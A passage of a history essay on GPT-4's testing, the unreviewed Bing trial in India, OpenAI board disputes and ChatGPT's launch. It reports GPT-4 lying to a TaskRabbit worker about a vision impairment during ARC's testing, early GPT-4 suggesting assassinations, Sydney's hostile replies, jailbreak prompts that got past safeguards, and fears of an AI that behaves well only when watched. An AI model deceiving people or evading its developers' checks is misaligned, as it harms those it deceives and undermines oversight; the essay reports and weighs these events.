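α and k are positive constants. The typical pass rate is about 20% when the left side is 1.6 and about 67% when it is 0.4. OpenAI recorded its forecasts before training ended, using models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's computing power. It sorted all but the 15 hardest exercises into six groups by difficulty. Most of the forecasts were close, but GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest group.

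This method works only on problems that all the smaller models solve at least occasionally, because otherwise there is no pass rate to extrapolate. It therefore can't forecast an ability that first appears in the largest model, and that matters a good deal for safety. Trends can also reverse. Models had been getting worse at a task called Hindsight Neglect as they grew, but GPT-4 did better.

Staff had to discover the rest by trying the model. The scores OpenAI published in March 2023 show roughly what they would have found:

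| Test | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU, exam questions in 57 subjects | 70.0% | 86.4% |
| HumanEval | 48.1% | 67.0% |
| AP Calculus BC (marked from 1 to 5) | 1 | 4 |
| AP Biology | 4 | 5 |
| AP English Literature | 2 | 2 |

Advanced Placement (AP) exams are tests that American high-school students take for college credit. DeepMind had kept Gopher, which scored 60% on MMLU, private for a year. GPT-4's improvement over GPT-3.5 was uneven. It was no better at writing about literature, and in competitive programming both models ranked below 95% of human contestants.

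### Bill Gates's biology exam

Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates had been meeting OpenAI's team since 2016. According to The New York Times' *Ego, Fear and Money*, he told them at a dinner in 2022 that he doubted large language models could work, and that he would remain sceptical until one did something that required critical thinking, such as passing the AP Biology exam. In his essay, reprinted by SHRM as *The Age of AI has Begun*, he recalled expecting the challenge to keep OpenAI busy for two or three years.

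A few months later, at a demonstration for Gates, Greg Brockman put 60 multiple-choice questions to GPT-4. Chelsea Voss of OpenAI graded the answers and found one wrong. GPT-4 then answered six open-ended questions, and Gates thought the answers were outstanding, according to a passage of his essay quoted by Zee News. He later called the demonstration "the most stunning demo I've ever seen in my life". Business Insider, which reported that remark, dates the demonstration to August 2022, while Gates's essay dates it to September.

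Gates was one of the best-connected people in the industry, yet he thought OpenAI was years away from what he had asked for, when its older model could probably do it already, or nearly so. In OpenAI's later tests, GPT-3.5 scored 4 out of 5 on AP Biology, a comfortable pass. Its underlying model had finished training in early 2022, though OpenAI may have tested a later version.

The demonstration was less informative as a test of GPT-4. Gates happened to choose a subject the model was very good at, and he would presumably have been less impressed by its literary criticism. OpenAI found that a minority of the questions in the exams whose results it published had appeared in GPT-4's training data. It also scored the model with those questions removed and reported the lower of the two scores. Some overlap could have helped GPT-4 with Gates's multiple-choice questions, though it would explain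 the six written answers less well.

Other people at OpenAI seemed less sure how much of an advance GPT-4 was. Nathan Labenz, whose company Waymark was an OpenAI customer, got access to the model in August. In his November 2023 essay, *Did I get Sam Altman fired from OpenAI?*, he recalled telling staff in a customer interview that he already preferred it to seeing a human doctor. They replied that it was definitely stronger than earlier models, but that those hadn't broken through and this one might not either. Labenz later concluded that most of the staff weren't yet using AI much in their own work, because the earlier models had been too weak to help them. The interviewers may also have been trying not to lead him.

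### The fire at Tenaya Lodge

In September 2022, according to Hao's *Empire of AI*, OpenAI's technical leaders held an offsite at Tenaya Lodge, a resort near Yosemite National Park, where Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, burned a wooden effigy. *The Empire of AI*, an unsigned review of the book, explains that the effigy stood for an AGI that seemed to be aligned, meaning that it wanted what its makers wanted, until they discovered that it was deceiving them. OpenAI's duty would then be to destroy it.

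An earlier report gives a different date. In November 2023, Hao and Charlie Warzel wrote in The Atlantic that Sutskever had burned an effigy at a leadership offsite "earlier this year", which would be 2023. Business Insider's *OpenAI's Ilya Sutskever once burned a wooden effigy to show his commitment* (2023) repeats that account, which came from two people familiar with the event, and adds that the figure represented "unaligned" AI and that Sutskever had commissioned it from a local artist.

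Willison (2023) noted in *20th November 2023* that the Atlantic article drew on Hao's research for the book, so the two accounts are not independent. Their dates could both still be right, because according to the unsigned review, Sutskever burned an effigy at two separate retreats. That would also explain why one account describes a gathering of technical leaders and the other a leadership offsite. There may also have been only one fire, in which case one of the dates is wrong. The book is more specific, naming the place and the month, but nobody has publicly confirmed either version.

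September 2022 was after GPT-4 finished training and before anyone outside OpenAI had heard of ChatGPT, so if the book is right, the fear behind the ceremony was not a reaction to ChatGPT's success. The symbol represented a machine that behaves well while it is being watched. Such a machine would pass the tests a lab relies on, while an openly hostile one would be fairly easy to recognise. Sutskever evidently thought this worth impressing on the people who built OpenAI's models.

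The fire is much harder to connect to anything OpenAI decided. There is no record that Sutskever thought GPT-4 was deceptive, or that anyone at the lodge proposed delaying it. Sutskever had backed the enormous training run for GPT-3, and OpenAI launched ChatGPT about two months after the offsite. Burning an effigy also required no sacrifice from the company, whereas postponing a product would have. Hao argues in *Gods and Demons* that the people at OpenAI who feared AGI and those who longed for it both increasingly saw it as inevitable and thought people like themselves should control it. Someone with those beliefs can be sincerely afraid of a deceptive AGI and conclude that OpenAI should hurry to build a good one.

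People often tell this story alongside a later one about Sutskever. "We're definitely going to build a bunker before we release AGI," he told his team in 2023, according to an excerpt from Hao's book reported by Fortune (2025). He added that getting into the bunker would be optional. Futurism's *Hunker Down* dates the remark to that summer and reports that two other people present confirmed it. The remark is better attested than the fire, but it isn't evidence of how staff saw GPT-4 in autumn 2022, because ChatGPT and GPT-4 were already on sale when he made it and he was talking about a system that did not exist. His comment that some AI models might be "slightly conscious" came closer to that period, months before ChatGPT's release, but it was about models in general.

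### The red team

In August 2022, OpenAI began recruiting outside experts to test GPT-4. It eventually engaged more than 50, from fields such as cybersecurity, chemistry, biological and nuclear risk, disinformation, law, education and healthcare. OpenAI asked them to probe the model in their own subjects, look for its limits and try to make it do harmful things. They tested early versions, then versions with some safeguards, and OpenAI used their findings to decide what to fix and what to measure.

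OpenAI acknowledged that its selection of testers was skewed. Most had ties to English-speaking Western countries and considerable higher education or industry experience, so they were likely to look for the risks that universities and AI companies already worried about.

The system card covers the whole period up to March 2023, and most of its findings have no date. They describe a model that could help a malicious person with parts of a job but rarely with all of it:

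| Subject | What testers got from GPT-4 | Where it fell short |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Public but hard-to-find information, sometimes hours faster than with a search engine | Often vague or wrong, especially on instructions with several steps |
| Cybersecurity | Explanations of flaws in short programs, and realistic phishing emails when given background on the target | Poor at building attacks that used the flaws |
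| Propaganda | Text that could rival human propagandists' work, especially with a human editor | Invented facts |

One chemist's test showed how much more GPT-4 could do with tools. The tester connected it to a program for searching the scientific literature, a database of molecules, a planner for chemical synthesis and a tool for checking what suppliers sold. Starting from a leukaemia drug, GPT-4 used these tools to find similar compounds in a commercial catalogue. The tester then ordered one. The supplier required a university or laboratory address, but the package arrived at the tester's home. Someone could have followed the same steps starting from a poison instead of a leukaemia drug.

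GPT-4 failed the Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) test of whether it could copy itself and gather resources, but during the testing it deceived a worker on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit. It had messaged the worker for help with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots, and the worker asked whether it was a robot. The testers had prompted the model to reason in writing, and it wrote that it should not reveal that it was a robot and should make up an excuse. It then told the worker that it had a vision impairment.

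GPT-4's deception was less alarming than the AI that Sutskever's effigy represented. GPT-4 deceived a stranger while carrying out a task for its testers, who could read its reasoning. A model that deceived its own developers would be far harder to catch. Still, this was an example of a language model producing a useful lie without being told what lie to tell.

ARC's conclusion also applies to a weaker system than the one OpenAI sold. ARC could not train the model further for the task, and it did not have the final version, which could handle longer texts and was sometimes better at solving problems. The Federation of American Scientists' *How Do OpenAI’s Efforts To Make GPT-4 “Safer” Stack Up* quotes ARC calling its testing so far "insufficient for many reasons". Another tester, Aviv Ovadya, concluded that "red teaming alone is not enough".

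### Nathan Labenz and the board member

Labenz has given the fullest account of the early testing. He received GPT-4 as a customer, with a message encouraging him to come up with new features and products. He then asked whether there was a safety review he could join, and OpenAI put him on the red team. So OpenAI was letting customers look for commercial uses of the model while still finding out what its dangers were.

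By his count, he worked 80 hours a week for two months, unpaid. He thought the project was not up to par. He estimated that there were about 30 participants, roughly half of them active. OpenAI's figure is 50, probably because it kept recruiting after he left. Most participants had little skill at writing prompts, so they often underestimated the model, and OpenAI gave them little guidance or feedback.

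The early model was, in his words, "totally amoral", because its training had rewarded only helpfulness. When he played a radical who wanted to slow AI progress, it suggested assassinating leaders in the field and named them. Late in the project he tried a version that OpenAI expected to refuse unsafe requests, and it still answered a question about how to kill as many people as possible. The system card supports him on this point, as it includes a very similar question that GPT-4-early answered and GPT-4-launch refused.

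Labenz told OpenAI that he supported launching GPT-4 because the benefits would greatly outweigh the harm. But he said that the company did not have the model under control, and that without progress on safety the next generation might be too dangerous to release. When he asked whether GPT-4 had to meet any set conditions before release, OpenAI would not tell him.

Labenz then consulted a few friends in AI safety research, who suggested that he talk to the board. He had been using GPT-4 for more than two months when he spoke to a board member, whom he does not name. She had seen a demonstration of the model and heard that it was strong, but had never used it. She was confident she could get access if she wanted it.

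Another tester told OpenAI about the conversation. The company removed Labenz from the red team, saying it had heard that he was talking to people outside OpenAI. When the board member looked into his concerns, staff told her not to trust him. She thanked Labenz for the feedback and wrote that she would handle the matter internally from then on.

This is one man's recollection of events a year earlier. He published it within days of the board firing Altman, when a story about an uninformed board was bound to attract attention, and his essay includes neither OpenAI's side nor the board member's. OpenAI also had an ordinary reason to remove him, since he had discussed an unreleased model with friends outside the company. Any business would object to that, whatever his motives. His complaint would be stronger if he had gone only to the board.

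Labenz does not seem to hold a grudge against OpenAI, though. In the same essay he praised its later work on safety, said the company had earned a lot of his trust, and wrote that he would trust Altman more than most people to make the right decisions about AI. He blamed both Altman and the board member herself for the fact that she hadn't tried the model.

If Labenz is right about the board, its directors knew GPT-4 mainly from OpenAI's own demonstrations. That would have made it hard for them to put the mission before profit, as OpenAI's structure relied on them to do. Staff may have had good grounds for distrusting Labenz, but removing him also cut off a director's contact with someone who knew the model well and did not work for Altman.

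### What the forecasters advised

OpenAI also studied acceleration risk, the danger that the launch would make competitors hurry, which no red team could find by typing prompts.

OpenAI recruited forecasters with good records in prediction contests to estimate how changes to the timing, publicity and commercial terms of GPT-4's launch would affect concrete signs of acceleration in AI development. They predicted that several changes would reduce acceleration, including delaying the launch by a further six months and publicising it more quietly than GPT-3's. A separate evaluation concluded that GPT-4's main international effect would probably be to increase demand for competing products in other countries.

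The system card describes the approach as experimental and does not give the date of the study, the number of forecasters or the size of the predicted effects. Readers therefore can't tell how much six more months would have slowed the race.

OpenAI launched GPT-4 publicly on 14 March 2023. Fortune (2023) reported that subscribers paying $20 a month got it first and that others could join a waiting list. Stripe, Khan Academy and Duolingo were putting it into their products, and OpenAI demonstrated it on YouTube. The company withheld the model's size and training method, which made GPT-4 harder to copy, but competitors could still see what it did.

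OpenAI answered the recommendation on publicity by writing that recent releases had shown the limits of keeping quiet when a model offers new abilities that anyone can use. That is reasonable, since users will publicize the model themselves. But it weakens only that recommendation, and if anything it strengthens the case for the other, delaying release, because that is the main option left to a company that can't release a striking model quietly.

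OpenAI had told the public that it was particularly concerned about racing, and then published advice on how to reduce it without explaining why it hadn't followed that advice or why it rejected the longer delay. It could have argued that the forecasters had considered only one risk, and that waiting would have kept a useful product from people, postponed what OpenAI could learn from users, and perhaps let a less careful company go first. These are serious arguments, and a company could accept the forecast and still launch because of them.

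### The months of testing

OpenAI's best defence is that it waited about seven months after training GPT-4 before launching it. OpenAI wrote that it spent six of those months on safety research, risk assessment and improvements, partly because of acceleration risk. Some safety work had started earlier, on unfinished versions of the model.

By OpenAI's figures, the work made GPT-4 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to respond to requests for forbidden content. In a test where the models completed sentences, GPT-4 produced toxic text 0.73% of the time, compared with 6.48% for GPT-3.5. One new method resembled the rules DeepMind had used for Sparrow. OpenAI wrote detailed marking schemes, had GPT-4 grade answers against them, and rewarded the model for refusing harmful requests and for not refusing harmless ones.

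OpenAI also used ChatGPT, which ran on an older model, to improve GPT-4. Users had flagged answers that weren't factual, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 on this data so that it would make things up less often. ChatGPT also reassured Labenz, who saw it as a trial of OpenAI's safeguards on a weaker model and found them far more effective than what he had seen on the red team.

The safeguards still had obvious weaknesses. OpenAI called them "brittle in some cases" and published examples of prompts that got around them. During testing, Labenz had written a prompt that got GPT-4 to help trick someone into giving away private information. He reported that it worked on every version of the model until November 2023, and that a subtler prompt still worked then.

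It is also unclear how much of the wait was restraint, because OpenAI has not said when it thought GPT-4 was ready to sell or whether it then waited any longer. Much of the same work made GPT-4 a better product, and people preferred its answers to GPT-3.5's on 70.2% of prompts. If OpenAI needed six months to finish the model anyway, its concern about a race did not lengthen the delay.

The testing shows that OpenAI was more careful with GPT-4 than a company interested only in speed would have been. It paid for work that delayed revenue, invited people to look for the model's flaws and published much of what they found. But it set no public standard that GPT-4 had to meet, and during those months Microsoft tried a version on users in India before the launch.

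## The GPT-4 test in India and the staff warnings about security

In late 2022, several months before GPT-4's launch, Microsoft tested an early version of the model on Bing users in India. It did so without approval from the Deployment Safety Board, a joint Microsoft and OpenAI body responsible for reviewing such models before release. OpenAI's directors reportedly learned of the test from an employee after a board meeting. By then, according to later reporting, staff had also warned OpenAI's leaders that outsiders could easily steal the company's secrets.

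### The Deployment Safety Board

Microsoft (2023) described the board in its response to the British government's AI safety summit. The two companies set up its processes in 2021 and agreed on capability thresholds, levels of ability at which a model needs a review. The review includes finding out what the model can do, and comes before the model's first release or its "downstream deployment", which presumably includes building it into a product like Bing.

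Public accounts of the India test do not name the board's members, so it is unclear how many came from each company or what happened when they disagreed. The board may also have had another name or form in 2022, because a Microsoft spokesman later said that a predecessor of the board had approved Microsoft's first GPT-4 products in early 2023. Helen Toner, who was an OpenAI director at the time of the test, said in her deposition for Musk's lawsuit that the safety board's methods became "somewhat less slapdash" over time, according to Elizabeth Lopatto's trial coverage for The Verge.

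The board could approve individual features as well as whole models, but it is unclear what it could do to a company that ignored it. When players of AI Dungeon broke OpenAI's rules, OpenAI could have cut off the small company that made the game. OpenAI had much less leverage over Microsoft, its main investor and supplier of computing power. The board probably depended on each company choosing to consult it.

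### The test

Daniel Kokotajlo, who joined OpenAI in 2022 to work on governance, told Kevin Roose (2024) of The New York Times that Microsoft had quietly begun testing in India a new version of Bing that some OpenAI employees believed contained GPT-4. He said he had been told that Microsoft did not have the safety board's approval. By his account, the board learned of the test from a series of reports that Bing was behaving strangely towards users, and then did nothing to stop Microsoft from releasing it more widely.

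Kokotajlo's account is second-hand, and he was not neutral, since he had resigned that April and was campaigning for more oversight of AI companies. But he had also risked losing shares worth about $1.7 million by refusing to sign a promise never to criticise OpenAI. Microsoft first denied his account and then confirmed the main part of it. Its earlier statements, reported by Semafor and Digital Trends, had mentioned only older models.

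| When | What Microsoft said about its tests in India |
|---|---|
| February 2023 | It had been testing a chat feature there since late 2020, using "earlier models" |
| June 2024, to Roose before publication | The tests had not used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model |
| June 2024, after publication | Bing had run "a small flight that mixed in results from an early version" of what became GPT-4 |

A flight is a trial on some of a product's users. The spokesman, Frank Shaw, added that the safety board had not reviewed the tests beforehand but had approved them later. His account leaves little doubt that Microsoft ran the tests without prior review. The later approval suggests that both companies thought the tests needed it.

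*India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, Madhyamam's summary of The New Yorker's 2026 investigation of Altman, adds that OpenAI had advised against the test. If so, Microsoft was more clearly to blame. But the article dates Microsoft's confirmation to 2026, two years after it happened, so its other details need support from other sources.

In its 2023 submission to the British government, Microsoft gave GPT-4 as an example of a model that had been through the joint review. This was accurate, but the submission didn't mention that Bing had once skipped the review. Microsoft may not have known this at the time, since Shaw said the company found out only "after more research".

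### What users reported

Microsoft received GPT-4 from OpenAI in the summer of 2022, but has not said exactly when the test ran or how many people it reached. By late November, according to Futurism, testers were complaining about the chatbot, code-named Sydney, on Microsoft's question-and-answer forum. Their complaints resembled those that followed Bing's launch in the West more than two months later. The headline of *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’* (Mollman, 2023) quotes one of the chatbot's reported replies. In February 2023 the chatbot told the journalist Roose that it wanted to escape the search engine and was in love with him.

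These complaints do not show how GPT-4 behaved, because an insulting reply in November could have come from either GPT-4 or an older model. Microsoft had been running Sydney in India on older models for about two years, and the test only mixed in some of GPT-4's results.

Whichever model was responsible, Microsoft had a warning about its product. OpenAI's advice that year was to begin with a small pilot, monitor it and review any incidents. The India test was a small pilot, and users volunteered reports of problems. Microsoft said what it learned in India had helped inform the new Bing, but the company evidently did not fix the chatbot's hostility before the launch.

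Rosie Campbell, a safety researcher at OpenAI from 2021 to 2024, testified at the trial that the India model did not present a huge risk. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* quotes her as saying that the company nevertheless needed "to set strong precedents as the technology gets more powerful". This is persuasive, because staff who see a review skipped when little is at stake have less reason to expect one when the stakes are higher and a delay would cost more. Her view of the immediate risk is harder to check, because the early GPT-4 that OpenAI's red team tested answered some very dangerous questions, and Microsoft has not said what safeguards it added to the version it used.

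Zvi argues that the test also had permanent effects, because text about Sydney entered later models' training data. But most of that text presumably comes from the February launch, which made the front page of The New York Times, so the India test probably added very little.

### How OpenAI's directors found out

The New Yorker reported that OpenAI director Tasha McCauley was leaving a board meeting when an employee pulled her aside and asked whether she knew about "the breach" in India. Altman had briefed the directors for many hours without mentioning it. "It just was kind of completely ignored," said Jacob Hilton, then a researcher at OpenAI.

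Keach Hagey, Altman's biographer, had told much the same story in The Wall Street Journal a year earlier. Windows Central's *Sam Altman's ouster as OpenAI CEO was reportedly a cocktail of deception* summarises her version, in which an independent director heard about the test from an employee after a meeting that Altman had attended. The two accounts may well come from the same people, so the second adds less support than it seems to, although Hilton gave his name.

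What Altman knew is less certain. Both accounts imply that he knew about the test and kept quiet, while Madhyamam writes that OpenAI's leadership did not hear about it at the time. Zvi's *OpenAI #12*, a 2025 post on Hagey's article, goes too far in saying that Altman "allowed" Microsoft to run the test, since Microsoft ran Bing and there is no evidence that anyone asked him for permission. By the day of the meeting, though, an ordinary employee knew enough to call the test a breach. Either Altman still hadn't heard, which would mean OpenAI had a reporting problem below the level of the board, or he had heard and left out something the directors needed to know.

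OpenAI's spokeswoman, Lindsey Held, told Roose that the company was proud of its safety record and gave employees several ways to raise concerns, including an anonymous hotline, but she did not address the India test.

At the trial, Musk's lawyers asked David Schizer, a professor of nonprofit law, about the unreviewed test. "If the CEO is withholding that information, it's a big problem," he replied, according to Business Insider's *Sam Altman had a bad day in court* (2026). Schizer was an expert witness paid $1,500 an hour, according to Piedmont Exedra, and his job was to assume that Musk's side had described the facts correctly. His answer explains why the omission would matter, but it isn't evidence that Altman deliberately withheld anything.

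### Three features and one approval

In the other dispute, according to the summary of Hagey's reporting in *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, Altman told the directors in the winter of 2022 that the joint safety board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Toner asked for the documents and learned that the safety board had approved only one.

If Hagey is right, this is stronger evidence against Altman than the India test, because he made a specific statement that written records contradicted. Toner discovered the error only because she asked for proof. Altman could have been mistaken, perhaps because he repeated what a subordinate told him or confused a feature under review with one that had passed. But directors ask about approvals because they cannot check everything themselves, and a careless answer would have misled them as much as a dishonest one.

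The documents are not public. The summaries of Hagey's reporting include no reply from Altman about the three features, though he has denied in general that he is dishonest.

In May 2024, Toner made a broader complaint on a podcast quoted by Fortune (2024), saying that Altman had given the directors "inaccurate information about the formal safety processes" on multiple occasions. The three features may be one of those occasions, so her statement is not separate evidence for the story. McCauley said in her deposition that the board "had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us". By the time they spoke publicly, both women had voted to dismiss Altman and lost the fight that followed, so they had a reason to defend their decision.

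Business Insider's trial report describes McCauley as saying that Altman had wrongly claimed legal clearance to launch GPT-4 Turbo in India without a review. This account seems to combine the 2022 test with a 2023 dispute over a different model. Mira Murati, then OpenAI's technology chief, also testified about the 2023 dispute, as Peters reported in *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*.

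If the safety board had approved only one of the three features, it was at least not approving everything immediately. That complicates Kokotajlo's criticism that OpenAI's safety procedures, including the board, rarely seemed to slow anything down. The board may have objected to the other two features or not yet reached them.

### Warnings about theft

A lab that withholds a model or its training methods relies on nobody stealing them. A thief who copied a model's parameters could run it without its safeguards, and the lab could not cut off their access. Stolen training methods alone could save a competitor months of work.

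In November 2026 Reuters reported that some OpenAI employees had raised concerns about security even before ChatGPT's launch. Its article, carried by AsiaOne as *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), cites five unnamed people familiar with the matter, who said that employees took their concerns to top leaders and the board of directors. The employees argued that controls were so lax that outsiders, including foreign governments, could fairly easily obtain sensitive information about OpenAI's technology.

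Most of OpenAI's code was in a single shared repository. Anyone with access could see the technical details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work. A spy, or a hacker with one employee's password, would have needed to get in only once to see them. Staff also worried about research documents kept on GitHub, a site for storing code, and Slack, a workplace messaging service. According to Radar Digital's *OpenAI* (2026), three of the sources added that researchers could change their internal model-testing tools without regular security reviews.

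Some employees came to believe that management cared more about keeping up with competitors such as Google and Anthropic than about security. That belief probably comes at least partly from later years. Before ChatGPT, Anthropic had no public product and Google was keeping its chatbots inside the company, so OpenAI had less to keep up with. Reuters covers years of complaints and does not date each one, so it is hard to tell what OpenAI's leaders had heard by November 2022.

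OpenAI replied that it is one of the most targeted organisations in the world and invests heavily in security. It said that much of its most sensitive work is in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that the shared repository does not contain the models' parameters. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Details Security Sprint as Reuters Reports Earlier Staff Warnings* (2026) adds that the company says its internal tools now get regular reviews. These answers describe 2026, so they could all be true even if the employees were right in 2022. The word "now" also suggests that the reviews were once less regular.

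An earlier theft lends the warnings some support. In early 2023 a hacker copied details from an online forum where OpenAI's staff discussed their latest technology, according to The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024). The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI built and stored its models. Executives told employees that April but did not inform the public or the police, because the hacker had taken no customer data and seemed to be a private individual. CryptoSlate quoted Matt Knight, OpenAI's head of security, as saying the company had "started investing in security years before ChatGPT", though even if it did, it may have spent too little.

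### Microsoft, the board and the wider culture

The evidence is strongest against Microsoft, which admitted testing the model before the safety board reviewed it. Microsoft had helped design the process, so it almost certainly understood the board's purpose.

There is also good evidence that OpenAI failed to keep its directors informed. They seem to have learned of the India test by accident, and Toner had to correct what Altman had told them about approvals. On a matter unrelated to safety reviews, Altman did not tell the directors that he had taken ownership of OpenAI's Startup Fund, which invested in AI companies, according to Zvi's summary of Hagey's article. Altman described this as a temporary step taken for tax reasons. But OpenAI spokeswoman Liz Bourgeois said that the company had told the directors about the 2023 hack, according to CryptoSlate.

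The case for a wider cultural failure is weaker because it depends heavily on anonymous sources and former employees who left unhappy. Some of the evidence also comes from much later. For example, *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (The Straits Times, September 2026) reported that executives had told two worried employees that tests had to move quickly to keep a release on schedule. That resembles the complaints about 2022, but OpenAI was a far larger company by then.

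Some employees took the rules seriously in 2022. One thought the India test was a breach and told a director, and others reportedly took their fears about theft to the company's top leaders. The weakness was in how leaders responded. Neither Kokotajlo nor Hilton described any consequence for Microsoft, which released its GPT-4 chatbot to the wider public in February 2023.

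## The launch of ChatGPT in November 2022

OpenAI's staff spent much of 2022 preparing to release GPT-4. In mid-November, executives told them to release a free chatbot first, using an older model, and gave them about two weeks. ChatGPT went online on 30 November and had a million users within five days. Most of the staff who had guessed how many people would use it expected tens of thousands.

### How OpenAI trained it

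ChatGPT is a version of GPT-3.5 that OpenAI adjusted for conversation, using the method behind its InstructGPT family of models. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* described that method in March 2022. OpenAI's researchers started with GPT-3, which had learned only to continue text and so often failed to do what people asked. It might answer a request by writing three more requests, since lists of requests are common on the web. The researchers hired about 40 contractors, whom they chose with a screening test, and retrained the model in three steps.

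First, the contractors wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts, many of them from OpenAI's customers, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers.

Next, the contractors ranked the models' answers to another 33,000 prompts, four to nine answers at a time. Ranking four answers gives 6 comparisons between pairs, and ranking nine gives 36. A separate network, the reward model, learned from these comparisons to give higher scores to the answers the contractors preferred. Anthropic's preference model worked the same way.

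In the last step, the model answered some 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and training made high-scoring answers more likely. A model trained like this can drift towards odd text that happens to fool the scorer, so the researchers subtracted a penalty:

reward = r − β × log(P_new / P_old)

Here r is the reward model's score for an answer, P_new is the probability the model now gives that answer, P_old is the probability it gave after the first step, and β is a positive constant. If training has made an answer 100 times as likely as before, the penalty is β × log(100), or about 4.6β. The model can still change, but larger changes need a higher score to offset the penalty.

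The contractors preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to answers from the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion parameters, the contractors preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% if GPT-3's prompt included examples to help it follow instructions. On tasks where the answer should use only the text supplied, such as summaries, InstructGPT made up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. InstructGPT also produced about 25% fewer toxic answers than GPT-3 when asked to be respectful, but it was no less biased.

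These comparisons measure what people prefer, not what a model knows. A model a hundred times smaller than GPT-3 was much better at giving people what they had asked for, but it was not more knowledgeable. The judges were mostly the contractors whose preferences had shaped the training, although a separate group who had produced no training data had similar preferences. During training, the researchers put helpfulness first when it conflicted with avoiding harm, and left the harder choices to later work.

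For ChatGPT, OpenAI's trainers wrote whole conversations in which they played both the user and the assistant, with suggestions from a model. OpenAI then mixed in the InstructGPT data, rewritten as dialogue, and repeated the ranking and scoring steps several times. In an example from OpenAI's launch post, a user asked about Christopher Columbus coming to America in 2015. InstructGPT replied that Columbus was very excited to be there, while ChatGPT pointed out that he had died in 1506.

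The same post warned that ChatGPT sometimes wrote plausible nonsense, and that this was hard to fix. One reason is that human demonstrations can train a model to make up answers. For example, if a trainer's answer includes the date of a battle and the model hasn't learned that date, the demonstration trains it to state a date anyway. Training ChatGPT to be more cautious made it decline questions it could have answered correctly.

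### What was new

Very little of ChatGPT's technology was new. In *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built*, an oral history for MIT Technology Review (Heaven, 2023), Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's alignment team, said that customers had been able to use the same basic models for almost a year. John Schulman, a co-founder who worked on ChatGPT, said its scores on standard tests were not substantially different from those of its predecessors. On launch day, VentureBeat's *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT and GPT-3.5 series as GPT-4 rumors fly* presented ChatGPT alongside a related model for developers that OpenAI had also trained with human feedback.

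Earlier models had reached people mainly through a pay-per-use service for software developers, who had to learn how to phrase a prompt. ChatGPT was a free web page where anyone could type a question in ordinary words, see what was wrong with the answer and ask again. Liam Fedus, another researcher on the project, told Heaven that the conversational training data turned out to help a great deal.

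OpenAI's customers had given few hints that people wanted conversation. Only 8.4% of the prompts used to train InstructGPT's reward model were chat, compared with 45.6% that asked the model to write something. But a service built for developers would attract few people who simply wanted to talk to a computer, so the figure is weak evidence of what other people wanted.

### The decision to launch

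OpenAI had been moving towards a chatbot for about a year. The Verge's *Inside the launch — and future — of ChatGPT* (2024) traces the idea to WebGPT, an experimental tool from December 2021 that could search the internet and write answers. The team liked its conversational interface and began connecting a similar one to GPT-3.5.

The team also considered building something narrower than a general chatbot. According to *Nick Turley on ChatGPT*, a summary of an interview with the product's head, the project began at a hackathon, and volunteers then spent a couple of months on prototypes such as a meeting bot and a coding tool. People who tried the prototypes kept using them for all kinds of other tasks. Schulman argued for a general chatbot, and the team eventually agreed.

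Kevin Roose gave an early account of the launch decision in his New York Times column of 3 February 2023, which the blog post *ChatGPT Is Kicking Off an A.I. Arms Race!* (Tony, 2023) reprints in full. His sources said that some top OpenAI executives feared a rival would upstage them by releasing a chatbot before GPT-4 came out, and that they thought feedback on an older model would help them improve the new one. An executive whom Roose does not name told staff to release a chatbot built on the older model, and ChatGPT came out thirteen days later. The order confused some employees, who had expected to launch GPT-4 in early 2023 along with a few chatbots built on it.

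Fedus and his colleague Christina Kim described the decision differently to The Verge. They remembered a debate in which some people wanted to wait for GPT-4 or a more polished product. They said that Schulman had the deciding vote, and that he and Altman both thought it important to get AI into people's hands quickly. Schulman also chose the date. The evidence best supports Schulman and Altman as the people who pushed for an early release, but neither account establishes who first suggested releasing ChatGPT before GPT-4.

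Three accounts of how long ChatGPT took to build describe the final push to a public release. Roose gives thirteen days, The Verge reports a two-week sprint for which the team cancelled Thanksgiving, and Lenny's Newsletter's *Inside ChatGPT* reports a ten-day sprint. Kim said that much of the system existed by then, and Schulman said that testers had been using earlier versions for a few months. The sprint therefore turned a working prototype into a website rather than building ChatGPT from scratch.

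Unnamed people told Roose about the fear of a rival, and OpenAI declined to comment for his column. But these sources were describing events only two months old. The employees who gave their names were looking back on a success, and they preferred to talk about learning and access. Their explanation is more flattering to the company, but it could still be true. On OpenAI's own podcast (OpenAI, 2025), Turley said the team was so keen to get feedback quickly that it left out a history of past conversations, though it expected people to want one. This was also the first feature users asked for.

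OpenAI probably released ChatGPT both to get feedback and to avoid being upstaged. The wish for feedback explains why it released an old model when it had a much better one in reserve, and the fear of being upstaged explains the hurry. The Atlantic's *The World Still Hasn't Made Sense of ChatGPT*, an anniversary article, also gives both reasons for Altman's decision to push the launch. The fear was reasonable, since Google was already letting small groups try LaMDA and Anthropic had Claude. Money was a less immediate motive, because ChatGPT was free, carried no advertising and cost OpenAI a few cents per conversation.

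OpenAI called ChatGPT a "research preview". Sandhini Agarwal, who worked on policy at the company, told Heaven that staff saw it as a taste of a more polished version and a way to find its flaws. Fedus said they did not want to oversell it. The label appears to have reflected OpenAI's real intentions, and the company announced ChatGPT with little more than a blog post and a tweet from Altman. But the label did not limit who could use ChatGPT or what they could use it for.

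### What the staff expected

OpenAI had some evidence that ChatGPT would do poorly. It had demonstrated a chatbot at a Microsoft conference earlier that year, and hardly anyone noticed. Meta's chatbot BlenderBot had flopped, and in November Meta withdrew Galactica, a model for scientific writing, after three days because it generated fake research.

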